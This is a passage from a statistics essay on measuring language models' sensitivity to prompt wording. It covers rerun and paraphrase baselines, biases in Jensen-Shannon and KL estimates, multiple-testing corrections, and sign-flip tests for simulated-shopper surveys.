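In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) found lower overlaps when they sent German prompts to four AI search engines up to ten times within a day. The overlap in brands was 48% for consumer electronics, 46% for telecommunications and 33% for sporting goods, and for individual prompts it ranged from below 20% to above 80%. If the reworded prompts in the brand study resembled the sporting-goods ones, an overlap of 29% between wordings would be only slightly lower than the 33% from repetition alone. Schulte and colleagues counted every brand mentioned, not only those recommended, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

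A baseline should come from the same data collection as the comparison. In a separate set of the team's daily runs, brands overlapped by 45–59% between consecutive days, more than between reruns on the same day. Waiting a day should not make the answers more alike, so the difference probably comes from how the team collected and filtered the two sets.

The Unusual team could have computed a matched baseline at no extra cost, because they ran every variant 20 times. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues give a formula that uses such reruns. They apply it to pairs of engines, but it works equally well for two wordings A and B:

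penalty = ½(s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB.

Here s_AA is the average similarity between reruns of A, s_BB is the same for B, and s_AB is the average similarity between an answer to A and an answer to B. A penalty of zero means that answers to the two wordings are, on average, as similar to each other as reruns of the same wording.

The brand study appears not to have used the same method for all its overlaps. For gpt-5.4-mini, lists overlapped by 50% among low-effort runs and 54% among high-effort runs, but by 59% between the two groups. With this similarity score, the average overlap between two sets of runs can't exceed the mean of the averages within them, here 52%, by more than a small chance error. Overlap drops enough from reruns to rewordings that phrasing probably does affect which brands appear, but the size of the drop is uncertain until someone computes both figures from the same prompts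 with the same method.

### Three distances between answer distributions

The overlap score compares two lists. With repeated runs, a researcher can also estimate how often the model names each brand first and compare these answer distributions across wordings. Even with the same wording, two reruns in *Ask Again* named different first items 32% of the time.

Let a question have K possible answers, with probabilities p₁ to p_K under one wording and q₁ to q_K under the other. Three distances are common:

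- **Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ|p_k − q_k|. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two wordings give to any set of answers.
- **Kullback-Leibler divergence**, or KL, is Σ p_k ln(p_k/q_k). It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the first wording. Swapping the wordings changes its value.
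- **Jensen-Shannon divergence**, or JSD, compares each wording with the average of the two, m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2. It is ½ KL(p to m) + ½ KL(q to m), and swapping the wordings makes no difference. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat* and its maximum is ln 2, or 0.693. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1.

For the four-option question from the sample-size calculation, suppose a model names the four brands first with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 under one wording, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 under the other. Total variation is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10. KL is 0.046 nats in one direction and 0.052 nats in the other. JSD is 0.012 nats, so a shift of ten percentage points from one brand to another looks tiny on the JSD scale.

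### Why two samples of one wording differ

Now suppose that the wording has no effect and that all four brands are equally likely. A researcher draws ten answers for each wording. The brands appear 4, 3, 2 and 1 times under the first wording and 2, 2, 3 and 3 times under the second. The estimated total variation is 0.30 and the estimated JSD is 0.053, although both true values are zero. Because a distance can't be negative, these errors don't cancel out over many such experiments, and the average estimate is also above zero.

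JSD equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two separate entropies, where *entropy*, −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its answers. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015), which deals with the responses of nerve cells, explains that an entropy estimated from observed frequencies is too low on average, because a finite sample looks less even than its source. The error is larger in smaller samples. Each wording's entropy is estimated from n draws and the average distribution's entropy from 2n, so the two separate entropies are underestimated more, and the estimated JSD is too large on average.

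The G test for a table of counts shows how large. With n draws per wording, let p̂_k and q̂_k be the observed shares and m̂_k their average. The observed counts are n·p̂_k and n·q̂_k, and the expected count is n·m̂_k for both wordings. Putting these counts into the formula for G gives

G = 2n Σ p̂_k ln(p̂_k/m̂_k) + 2n Σ q̂_k ln(q̂_k/m̂_k) = 4n × JSD.

The Fisher table had a G of 4.03 with 100 draws per wording, so its JSD is 4.03/400, or 0.010. When wording has no effect, G approximately follows the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is K − 1. The expected JSD is therefore

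(K − 1)/(4n).

*Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Stewart, 2019) derives the average error directly for any two distributions and any two sample sizes. The leading term reduces to the same expression when the distributions and sample sizes are equal. An earlier physics paper, *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002), approximated the mean, variance and distribution of JSD for random sequences.

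The formula assumes a reasonable number of draws. These are the averages for four equally likely answers and no effect of wording:

| Draws per wording | JSD from the formula | JSD, more precisely | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.092 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0076 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 0.03 |

With ten draws, noise alone produces a JSD more than seven times the true value of 0.012 in the four-brand example. With 100 draws, it produces a total variation of 0.10, the same as the ten-point shift would give. Taking ten times as many draws divides the error in JSD by ten, but the error in total variation by only about three.

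The error also grows with the number of possible answers. For 20 equally likely brands, two batches of 100 answers to the same wording have an average total variation of about 0.24. Open-ended questions will therefore look more sensitive to wording than multiple-choice ones, even if wording affects neither.

Similar errors explain why Rauba and colleagues measured distances near 0.2 even for role instructions with no detectable effect. The formula doesn't apply to their distances because they computed JSD from similarity scores, and scores that share an answer aren't independent.

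### Answers that one wording never produced

The KL estimate is also infinite whenever a brand appears in the first sample but not in the second, because the formula divides by zero. With four equally likely brands and ten draws per wording, this happens in 21% of experiments even though the true KL is zero. With dozens of brands, it nearly always happens. JSD avoids this because the average distribution gives every observed brand a share above zero.

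The usual fix is *smoothing*, which adds a small constant c to every count. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses a version that smooths only the second sample. If there are K possible answers, an answer seen N times in n draws gets the estimated probability (N + c)/(n + Kc). This makes KL finite, but the result depends heavily on c. Suppose there are four possible brands, and one makes up 30% of the first sample but never appears in the ten draws of the second. With c = 0.5, that brand alone contributes 0.59 to the KL estimate. With c = 0.01, it contributes 1.71. The formula also requires K, which nobody knows for a question such as "best CRM".

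### Correcting the estimate

The simplest way to correct the excess in JSD or total variation is to subtract a rerun baseline from the distance between the two wordings. The baseline is the distance between two batches of answers to the same wording. The batches must be as large as the samples in the main comparison. A baseline from batches of 100 draws, 0.0076 in the table, would remove less than a tenth of the noise in a ten-draw comparison. Ideally, the researcher measures a baseline for each wording, because the answers to one may vary more than the answers to the other.

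Subtraction works best with measures that average over pairs of single answers, such as the penalty formula. In the four-brand example, two reruns of the first wording name the same brand 30% of the time, two reruns of the second do so 26% of the time, and one run of each does so 27% of the time. The penalty is the average of the first two rates, 28%, minus the third, 27%, or 1 point. It always equals half the sum of the squared differences in probability, and its estimate is right on average for any number of draws because it never compares a draw with itself. For the same reason, the brand study's unequal run counts, 30 per prompt for its baseline and 20 for its rewordings, do no harm as long as the study averaged over pairs of single runs. However, because the differences are squared, those among rare answers barely affect the penalty.

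The *Miller-Madow correction* works without a baseline. It adds (K − 1)/(2N), the leading term of the error, to an entropy estimated from N draws. (George Miller, who proposed it in 1955, is not the Miller who wrote about error bars for evaluations.) For two wordings with all K answers observed, this lowers the JSD estimate by (K − 1)/(4n). In the ten-draw example above, the corrected estimate is 0.053 − 0.075 = −0.022. Some corrected estimates have to be negative for their average to be close to zero when the true distance is zero.

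*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) notes that much of the literature on such corrections assumes a known, finite number of possible answers. Researchers who don't know K often use the number of answers they have seen. The correction then lowers JSD by (s − 1)/(4n), where s is the number of answers that appear under both wordings, so it shrinks when the samples share few answers. Suppose a model chose among the same 1,000 equally likely brands under both wordings. Two samples of ten answers, one per wording, would have no brand in common about 90% of the time. The measured JSD would then be 0.693, the maximum, although the true value is zero, and the correction would raise it slightly.

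The *jackknife* estimates the error from the data. It recomputes the distance n times, leaving out a different draw each time, and then takes n times the full estimate minus (n − 1) times the average of the recomputed distances. If the error is a constant divided by n, it cancels exactly. Stewart applies the jackknife to the draws of one wording and then to those of the other, which reduces the average error from the order of 1/n to the order of 1/n². The method can be used without knowing K, but it requires the error to shrink in proportion to 1/n.

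That condition can fail when a few answers are common and many are rare. In *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) drew two samples of about 100,000 words each from the same distribution of English word frequencies. The average JSD was still about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.001 for a distribution with few rare items. They tried four entropy estimators, including Miller's. The corrected ones reduced the error, but in realistic data it still shrank more slowly than 1/n.

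AI recommendations probably have a long tail too. In *Ask Again*, one engine named 105 different items across 50 runs of a single prompt about board games. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, found that citations from three AI search engines follow a power law, in which a few sites get most of them and many others get very few. Many apparent differences between sites were within the measurement noise. Gerlach and colleagues suggest a variant of JSD whose error does shrink in proportion to 1/n in such cases. It equals a quarter of the sum of the squared differences in answer probabilities, which is half the penalty computed above, so it too gives rare answers little weight.

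A permutation test, the label shuffle used for free-text answers, measures the noise without changing the estimate. For brand lists, the shuffle has to move whole lists, because brands in the same list aren't independent. The average distance over the random splits is the distance to expect from noise alone.

That noise can differ a lot between models. *Compared to What?* drew ten answers to each version of 100 patient cases from two sizes of Llama 3.1. In one comparison, the average JSD between versions was almost the same for both models, 0.0201 and 0.0192. The difference between versions was significant for the larger model but not for the smaller one, whose random splits had an average JSD more than twice that of the larger model's. Comparing only the raw distances would have made the models look about equally sensitive.

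None of these methods makes a small sample precise. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues checked how often a sample identifies the item that an engine most often puts first. When the top two items were within 10 percentage points of each other, samples of eight runs identified it only about half the time, and samples of 25 runs about 60% of the time.

When the interface shows exact probabilities for single-token answers, the researcher can avoid the problem by using them directly in the distance formulas, as in the medical vignettes on patient gender. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of reworded physics questions, notes that for longer answers a researcher must instead either restrict the most likely tokens to a fixed list of answers or sample repeatedly, and that both add error. Web search is a further obstacle for brand recommendations, because the websites retrieved in two runs of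 the same prompt overlapped by only 40–74% in the brand study. Even a complete set of token probabilities would therefore describe the model's answer to only one set of search results.

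## Patient gender in medical vignettes: correcting for many tests

Exact token probabilities remove sampling error from a measured distance, but they don't show whether a targeted edit matters more than any other rewording. *Compared to What?* tests this by changing the patient's gender in medical questions where gender should make no difference.

The team took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, excluding those in which gender is clinically relevant. They swapped every gendered term, such as "he" and "she", and compared a model's answers to the two versions. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose answer differs between two versions. For a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the flip rate was 14.9%. When the team instead paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence in each question without changing the gender, the flip rate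 was 14.1%.

Swapping the patient's gender changed about 137 answers, and paraphrasing changed about 130. Without the paraphrases for comparison, a study might have reported that the patient's gender changes one diagnosis in seven.

The paper's abstract gives figures only for this model, which has 8 billion parameters. A larger model, with 70 billion, had flip rates of 7.4% for the gender swap and 6.0% for the paraphrase, or about 68 and 55 questions. The p-value for this difference is 0.038, so the larger model may be slightly sensitive to gender itself.

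### A paraphrase of the same size

The paraphrase baseline is only fair if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the targeted edit. To check this, the team paraphrased 100 patient cases, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As the share of changed tokens increased, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should see a doctor.

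A gender swap often changes only one or two words, so comparing it with a paraphrase that rewrites 40% of the text would make the swap look harmless even if gender mattered. A one-word paraphrase is also a poor comparison for a long edit, which would look harmful even if its content made no difference.

The team therefore asked another model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase each case until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. If 50 attempts failed, they kept the closest paraphrase that didn't exceed the target. In one case, about a patient whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens. The matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

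This worked for 98% of the gender edits, but much less well for edits that add a lot of text. For example, making the same patient sound more expressive took 222 token changes, while the closest paraphrase had 142. In such cases the baseline is too small, so the targeted edit looks more influential than it is.

Paraphrases that change the medical meaning can also hide an effect of the targeted edit. The baseline then includes the effects of those changes in meaning, so the edit needs a larger effect to stand out. A non-significant result therefore means only that the effect of the edit was hard to tell from the effect of these paraphrases.

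### Testing distances in pairs

Flip rates discard a lot of information. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 95% to the original case, 85% after a gender swap and 93% after a paraphrase. "Yes" is by far the most likely answer to all three versions, so the answer usually doesn't flip. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original is 0.0145 nats for the gender swap and 0.0009 for the paraphrase, so the swap had a larger effect on this question.

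The paired test repeats this subtraction for every question:

1. Compute the distance between the answers to the original and to the targeted edit.
2. Compute the distance between the answers to the original and to the paraphrase.
3. Subtract the second distance from the first.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

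The result is a *t-statistic*. With 100 questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the statistic exceeds 1.66. The test is one-sided because the team only wanted to know whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase.

Pairing helps because some questions are much more sensitive to edits than others. A borderline case may produce large distances for both edits, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so for flip rates the team used a bootstrap that resamples questions and keeps each question's two edits together.

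On MedQA, the small model's average JSD was 0.101 for gender swaps and 0.096 for paraphrases (p = 0.285). The larger model's was 0.041 for gender swaps and 0.032 for paraphrases (p = 0.016).

### MedPerturb with a baseline

The reanalysis mainly targeted *The MedPerturb Dataset*, a study by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025). They asked four models and 36 medical students three yes/no questions about each patient: whether the patient can manage at home, should come in, and needs resources such as a lab test. They edited the cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") and adding colourful language ("wow", "really"). They concluded that gender and style influence models more than clinicians, but they had no paraphrase baseline.

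Their conclusion also depends on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original cases predict the answers to the edited ones. Gourabathina and colleagues treat a higher value as a sign of stability, but the value also depends on how evenly the answers are split. For a model that says "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and never changes an answer, it is 0.056 nats. For clinicians who say "yes" half the time and change 20% of their answers, equally in both directions, it is 0.193 nats. The models in the study nearly always recommended resources and seldom recommended home care, so their low scores may partly reflect lopsided answers.

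*Compared to What?* repeated the experiment on 100 cases with two Llama 3.1 models and compared the edits with paraphrases matched in size. It ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two models and five measures: the flip rate, mutual information, a correlation between the answers, and two distances, JSD and KL. After correction for multiple tests, 5 were significant. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, so they amount to one finding measured in several ways. For the home care question, the flip rate was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrases.

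None of the tests of gender edits was significant, and the edits' flip rates ranged from 2 percentage points below to 1 point above those of the paraphrases. This is reassuring but doesn't establish equivalence, because the team set no equivalence margin and had only 100 cases.

The team also compared each edit with a rerun baseline, using ten sampled answers per prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers differed from the original by more than sampling noise. In 12 of these, the edit's effect was not significantly larger than the paraphrases' on any measure. Those 12 included the gender swap on two of the three questions for the larger model.

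This suggests that researchers who used only a rerun baseline would attribute to gender or tone many effects that any rewording might produce. But the size of the drop from 14 to 2 is hard to interpret. The team used sampled answers and tested for any difference in the rerun test, while in the paraphrase test they used exact probabilities or majority votes and tested for a larger difference. The paraphrase test was therefore stricter, and the team did not try to separate the effect of that strictness from the effect of the baseline.

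### Controls and a simulation

To check that the procedure can detect a real effect, the team tested it on the question "Is this patient male?", whose answer must depend on gender. Swapping the gender flipped 87% of the small model's answers and 96% of the large model's, and every measure was significant.

As a negative control, they asked the same question with the patient one year older, which should change nothing. For the small model, four of the five measures were not significant, but KL had a p-value of 0.046. Five measures on two models make ten tests, and ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 5% by chance about 40% of the time, so this result is unsurprising.

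The team also simulated experiments with a known true effect. They added random shifts to the models' real probabilities for the 100 cases to represent the paraphrase and the targeted edit, with an extra shift for the edit. When the extra shift was zero, the tests gave false positives 4.3% of the time on average. When it was moderate, the two distances often detected it, while flip rates and mutual information rarely did better than chance.

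The distances did better than flip rates partly because the simulation computed them from exact probabilities, while it computed flip rates from one random answer per version, which adds sampling noise. A researcher who has to estimate the distances from samples would lose part of this advantage. The advantage was largest for the question about resources, where the small model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so there were almost no flips to detect.

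### How false positives add up

Running many tests at the 5% level makes at least one false positive likely. A researcher with ten wordings of a question can compare 45 pairs. If wording has no effect and the 45 tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. Some pairs share a wording, so the tests are not independent, and the actual probability is lower, about 63% with equal numbers of draws per wording.

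The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) describes two main ways to limit false positives when running many tests. A researcher can control the *familywise error rate*, the probability of any false positive in a set of tests, or the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The **Bonferroni** correction controls the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another.

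**Holm's method** gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), the third with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on. It rejects each hypothesis in turn until a p-value exceeds its threshold, then stops.

The **Benjamini-Hochberg** procedure controls the false discovery rate. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. It finds the largest p-value within its limit, then rejects the corresponding hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. The **Benjamini-Yekutieli** variant holds for any dependence, but it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 2.28 for five tests and 4.39 for 45.

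Suppose a researcher compares five rewordings with the original question and gets these p-values:

| Rewording | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
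| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |
| Significant | A, B, C, D without correction | A | A, B | A, B, C | A |

Holm's method stops at C, because C's p-value of 0.028 is above the limit of 0.0167, so only A and B are significant. Benjamini-Hochberg starts with the largest p-value instead. E and D are above their limits, but C is within its own, so A, B and C are all significant. Because C passes, B would be significant even if its p-value were 0.021, just above its limit.

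For the p-values 0.015, 0.025, 0.030, 0.200 and 0.720, from an exercise in Hemerik's book, Holm rejects no hypotheses, while Benjamini-Hochberg rejects the three with the smallest p-values. Both methods are valid because they limit different kinds of error. A company that would rewrite its prompts after a single significant result should probably limit the chance of any false positive. A researcher screening hundreds of wordings for later study can accept a few false positives.

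The role instructions that Rauba and colleagues tested, such as "Act as a doctor", are an example of the second situation. Eighteen of their 72 p-values were below 5%. Chance alone would produce three or four, so perhaps a fifth of the 18 are false positives. Their table is decent evidence that roles matter for some models, but weaker evidence of an effect in any single cell.

### Using the largest statistic

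Bonferroni and Holm have to allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. If the tests overlap heavily, both are stricter than necessary. A permutation method called *maxT* learns the overlap from the data. For ten wordings of a yes/no question, it works like this:

1. Compute the difference in "yes" rates for each of the 45 pairs, divided by its standard error and ignoring the sign.
2. Shuffle all the answers among the ten wordings, recompute the 45 statistics and record only the largest.
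3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and find the value that the recorded maximum exceeds 5% of the time.
4. Call every pair whose real statistic is above that value significant.

A refined version then removes the significant pairs and repeats the procedure with the rest, as Holm's method does.

The maxT method can detect substantially more effects than Holm's method. Hemerik tested whether each of 4,088 genes was related to how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces. Holm's method found 53 related genes and maxT found 74.

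The five measures in the MedPerturb reanalysis are dependent because they all come from the same model and cases. For the two distances, a researcher could randomly swap the labels "targeted edit" and "paraphrase" within each case and record the largest t-statistic. Using the same swap for both distances and all three questions preserves the dependence between the tests.

The method's guarantee requires that shuffling preserve the joint distribution of the statistics for the comparisons with no effect. When some of the ten wordings do change the model's answers, pooling all the answers can break this condition for the other wordings. Dividing each difference by its own standard error reduces the problem but doesn't remove it in small samples.

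### What belongs to a family

All these corrections depend on the number of tests in the *family*, the set over which the researcher wants to limit errors. The researcher has to choose this set, because the data don't determine it. The MedPerturb reanalysis treated the 12 tests for one model and one measure as a family, which gave a threshold of 0.05/12, or 0.004. With ten such families, the probability of at least one false positive could reach 40%, though overlap between the measures makes it lower. If all 120 tests were one family, the threshold would be 0.0004, and the flip-rate result for colourful language, with a p-value of 0.001, would no longer be significant.

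The choice of test family also changes the result for the larger model on MedQA, where the p-value for JSD was 0.016. If the family is one measure tested on two models, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025 and the gender effect is significant. Including the flip rates makes four tests and lowers the threshold to 0.0125, so the effect is no longer significant.

A sensible rule is to group all the tests that could have led to the same claim into one family. If the claim is "gender affects this model's triage advice", the family includes every question, gender edit and measure that could have supported it, including any that the researcher tried and left out of the paper. Choosing one main measure in advance makes the family smaller. Researchers should define the family before seeing the p-values.

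With Benjamini-Hochberg, adding tests can make other results significant. Suppose the researcher adds five positive controls like "Is this patient male?" to the list above, all with p-values near zero. The family now has ten tests, and D has the ninth smallest p-value, so its limit rises from 0.040 to 0.045 and D becomes significant. The researcher should therefore leave positive controls out of the family.

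### All pairs, or one reference wording

Many researchers first test whether any wordings differ, using the chi-square test for a larger table, and compare pairs only if that test rejects. Testing those pairs at 5% without correction is called *Fisher's least significant difference*. This procedure limits false positives when no wording matters, but not when some do. Suppose nine of ten wordings are equivalent and the tenth changes the answer drastically. The overall test rejects nearly every time, and the 36 pairs among the other nine produce at least one false positive in about 57% of experiments.

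*Tukey's honestly significant difference* avoids this by basing the threshold on the largest gap expected among all the wordings. For ten wordings with many draws each, two rates must differ by 3.16 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 3.26 for Bonferroni and 1.96 for a single test.

Researchers often don't need to compare every pair of wordings. If one wording is already in use, they can compare it with each of the nine alternatives to see which differ from it. The numbers of draws below give 80% power to detect a shift from 50% to 60% in any one comparison, based on the sample-size formula for two wordings with Bonferroni thresholds.

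| Plan for ten wordings | Tests | Threshold | Draws per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1 | 0.05 | 385 |
| Each alternative against a reference | 9 | 0.0056 | 640 |
| All pairs | 45 | 0.0011 | 825 |

Testing all 45 pairs therefore takes slightly more than twice as many draws per wording as testing one, and 1,000 tests would take only about three times as many. When every comparison uses the same reference wording, drawing that wording more often reduces the total number of draws needed. With nine alternatives, drawing the reference three times as often as each alternative cuts the total from 6,400 to about 5,100 for the same precision.

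*Compared to What?* includes a replication that tests every pair of patient groups in Q-Pain, a set of 50 patient cases used to check whether models deny pain treatment to some groups more than others. Four races and two genders make eight groups and 28 pairs. For GPT-2 Large, an old model, 13 pairs had p-values below 5%, and 5 remained significant after Bonferroni correction. When the paper compared one group's case with a paraphrase of the same case, all 28 p-values were below 5%, and 18 remained significant after correction.

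The team takes this as a reason to doubt that the 5 differences come from race. It is a reason for caution, but two effects can both be significant without being equally large. A direct test of the difference between them, like the paired test on distances, would be better evidence.

### Net shift and any change

Like McNemar's test on the English and Korean puzzles, a paired t-test on correct answers detects only a net shift in accuracy.

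In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on questions about social bias and general knowledge. They paraphrased the questions in five ways, including synonyms, formal style and a change between active and passive voice. For each model and type of paraphrase, they ran a paired t-test on whether each answer was correct. They warn that a non-significant result doesn't mean the model is insensitive to paraphrasing, because changes in opposite directions may cancel out.

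The paired t-test in *Compared to What?* doesn't have this problem because it uses distances, which can't be negative, so changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. To know what a test can detect, we therefore need to know which numbers went into it as well as its name.

A t-test may be non-significant because answer changes in opposite directions cancelled out, because the paraphrases changed few answers, or because there were too few questions to detect a difference. Any flips would still need to be compared with how often answers change when the same question is rerun with its wording unchanged.

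Averaging over types of paraphrase can hide net shifts as well. When Chataigner and colleagues averaged over all five types, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the bias questions was only 0.12% lower than with the original wording. But it rose by 1.92% with formal style and fell by 1.6% with synonyms. For another model, Gemma3-12B, changing the grammatical voice cut accuracy in abstract algebra by nearly 12%, while synonyms raised it by 5.56% in econometrics. However, five types of paraphrase and eight subjects make 40 combinations, and the most extreme of 40 noisy results will look large even if wording has no effect. Each result needs a test corrected for the number of comparisons before anyone treats it as a real effect.

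Distance tests can also miss effects because they ignore direction. In another experiment in *Compared to What?*, models read 4,472 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For the model Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But in a regression that accounted for the direction of the swap, changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities.) A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. Most biographies were so clear that the shift seldom changed the answer.

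Direction matters most in tests for discrimination. The same paper re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. It compared a reference profile, a white 60-year-old man, with 14 changes of age, race or gender. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 changes differed significantly from the paraphrases after Bonferroni correction.

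Those tests compared only the size of the changes, so their result doesn't rule out discrimination. Changing the race could consistently favour one group while paraphrases moved the log-odds just as far, but up in some scenarios and down in others. To test for discrimination, a researcher should compare the signed average shift under the change of race with the signed average shift under paraphrasing.

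## A survey of simulated shoppers: clustered errors and how to spend a sampling budget

Averaging over several wordings keeps one odd phrasing from deciding the result. But draws of the same wording resemble one another, so the average has a larger margin of error than it would if the draws were independent. In surveys of simulated customers, the usual tests can fail badly when researchers ignore this.

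In a survey of simulated shoppers, a researcher gives a language model a profile, called a *persona*, and asks whether that person would buy a product. Helm and Priebe built one to compare interest in sneakers and boots. One of their personas is a 59-year-old single woman, a professor with a high income. The prompt quotes a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and asks whether the persona would be interested in buying the same product. They used 100 personas, 50 wordings of the sneaker remark and 25 of the boot remark, and sampled 20 answers for each combination of persona and wording. This gave 150,000 answers from each of ten models, four from Mistral's Mistral 3 family and six from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family.

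### Sneakers against sneakers

To check two standard tests, the team split the 50 sneaker wordings into two halves and treated them as rival messages, A and B. Both halves advertise the same product, so any preference a test reports is a false positive. The team ran both tests on random subsets of the data. The *sign test* checks whether the share of personas who said "yes" more often to A than to B differs from one half. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the size of each persona's difference between A and B.

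Both tests should have rejected in 5% of runs, but in the worst configurations they rejected in more than 80%. With 50 personas, the sign test's false-positive rate was between 31% and 72% for nine of the ten models. The tenth, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "yes" every time, so the test had no differences to detect.

The tests fail because they treat each persona as independent evidence, although all the personas read the same wordings. Suppose the five wordings drawn for A happen to be slightly more appealing than the five drawn for B, so each persona has a 70% chance of leaning towards A. With 50 personas, the sign test rejects when 33 or more lean the same way, which happens 78% of the time in this case.

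Adding personas raises the false-positive rate. With 1,000 personas, a 55% chance of leaning towards A is enough for the test to reject nearly nine times in ten. In the team's data, the sign test's false-positive rate never exceeded 32% with 10 personas but reached 72% with 50. Increasing the number of wordings from five to ten hardly changed the rate. Extra wordings shrink both the accidental advantage of one message and the noise in each persona's answers, and the sign test depends only on the direction in which each persona leans.

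Helm and Priebe estimate that between 9% and 48% of the variation due to wording is common to all personas, depending on the language model. Their explanation of the false positives is right, but the statistical model they print doesn't produce them. In that model, each persona has a baseline log-odds of saying "yes", and wording number j adds one shift shared by all personas and another specific to the persona. The printed equations give wording j of message A and wording j of message B the same two shifts. If the product makes no difference, the two "yes" probabilities are then identical, and the answers differ only because of sampling noise. That noise is independent across personas, so the sign test would work properly, apart from ties. The excess false positives appear only if the wordings of the two messages are drawn separately, as in the split-half experiment.

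This suggests an easy way to improve the survey: a researcher could write each sentence once and insert "sneakers" or "boots", so that much of the sentence's own influence cancels out in the comparison. The team's lists aren't matched this way. The sneaker messages variously mention "trainers", "athletic casual shoes" and "running shoes", while all 25 boot messages say "boots".

### Flipping signs, one wording at a time

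Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test in which the wording, not the persona, is the unit of evidence:

1. For each wording number j, average the answers over all personas and draws, and subtract the "yes" rate for message B from the rate for message A.
2. Average these M differences. The result is the test statistic.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the labels A and B had been swapped for that wording, and compute the average again.
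4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

The sign-flip test relies on the fact that, if the product makes no difference, each wording's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. In the sneaker experiment, the test's false-positive rate was at most 8% for every model and configuration.

The test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no preference. Separately written lists could violate this assumption, for instance if a few odd sneaker wordings put buyers off and no boot wording does. The personas stay the same throughout, so a significant result applies to these personas and not necessarily to shoppers in general.

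### Why five wordings can't give a significant result

Suppose a survey uses five wordings, and all five favour A over B, by 12, 5, 9, 3 and 6 percentage points, an average of 7. There are 32 ways to assign plus and minus signs to these five differences, and only two of them, all plus and all minus, give an average as far from zero as 7. The two-sided p-value from a sign-flip test is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, and no set of five differences can produce a smaller one. With six wordings, the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031.

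Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, describe the same kind of sign-flip test for economists and state that it has power at the 5% level only with six or more clusters. They also require the sampled sign patterns to include the one that leaves the data unflipped. This is the plus-one correction for simulated p-values, which Helm and Priebe's algorithm omits.

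The limit contradicts a theorem in Helm and Priebe's paper, which states that the test's power approaches 1 as the number of personas grows, for any fixed number of wordings, even one. The proof assumes that the threshold for rejection ends up below the true effect. But with five or fewer wordings, the all-plus and all-minus patterns make up at least a sixteenth of all sign patterns, so the threshold at the 5% level equals the observed effect and the test never rejects. With one wording, the p-value is always 1.

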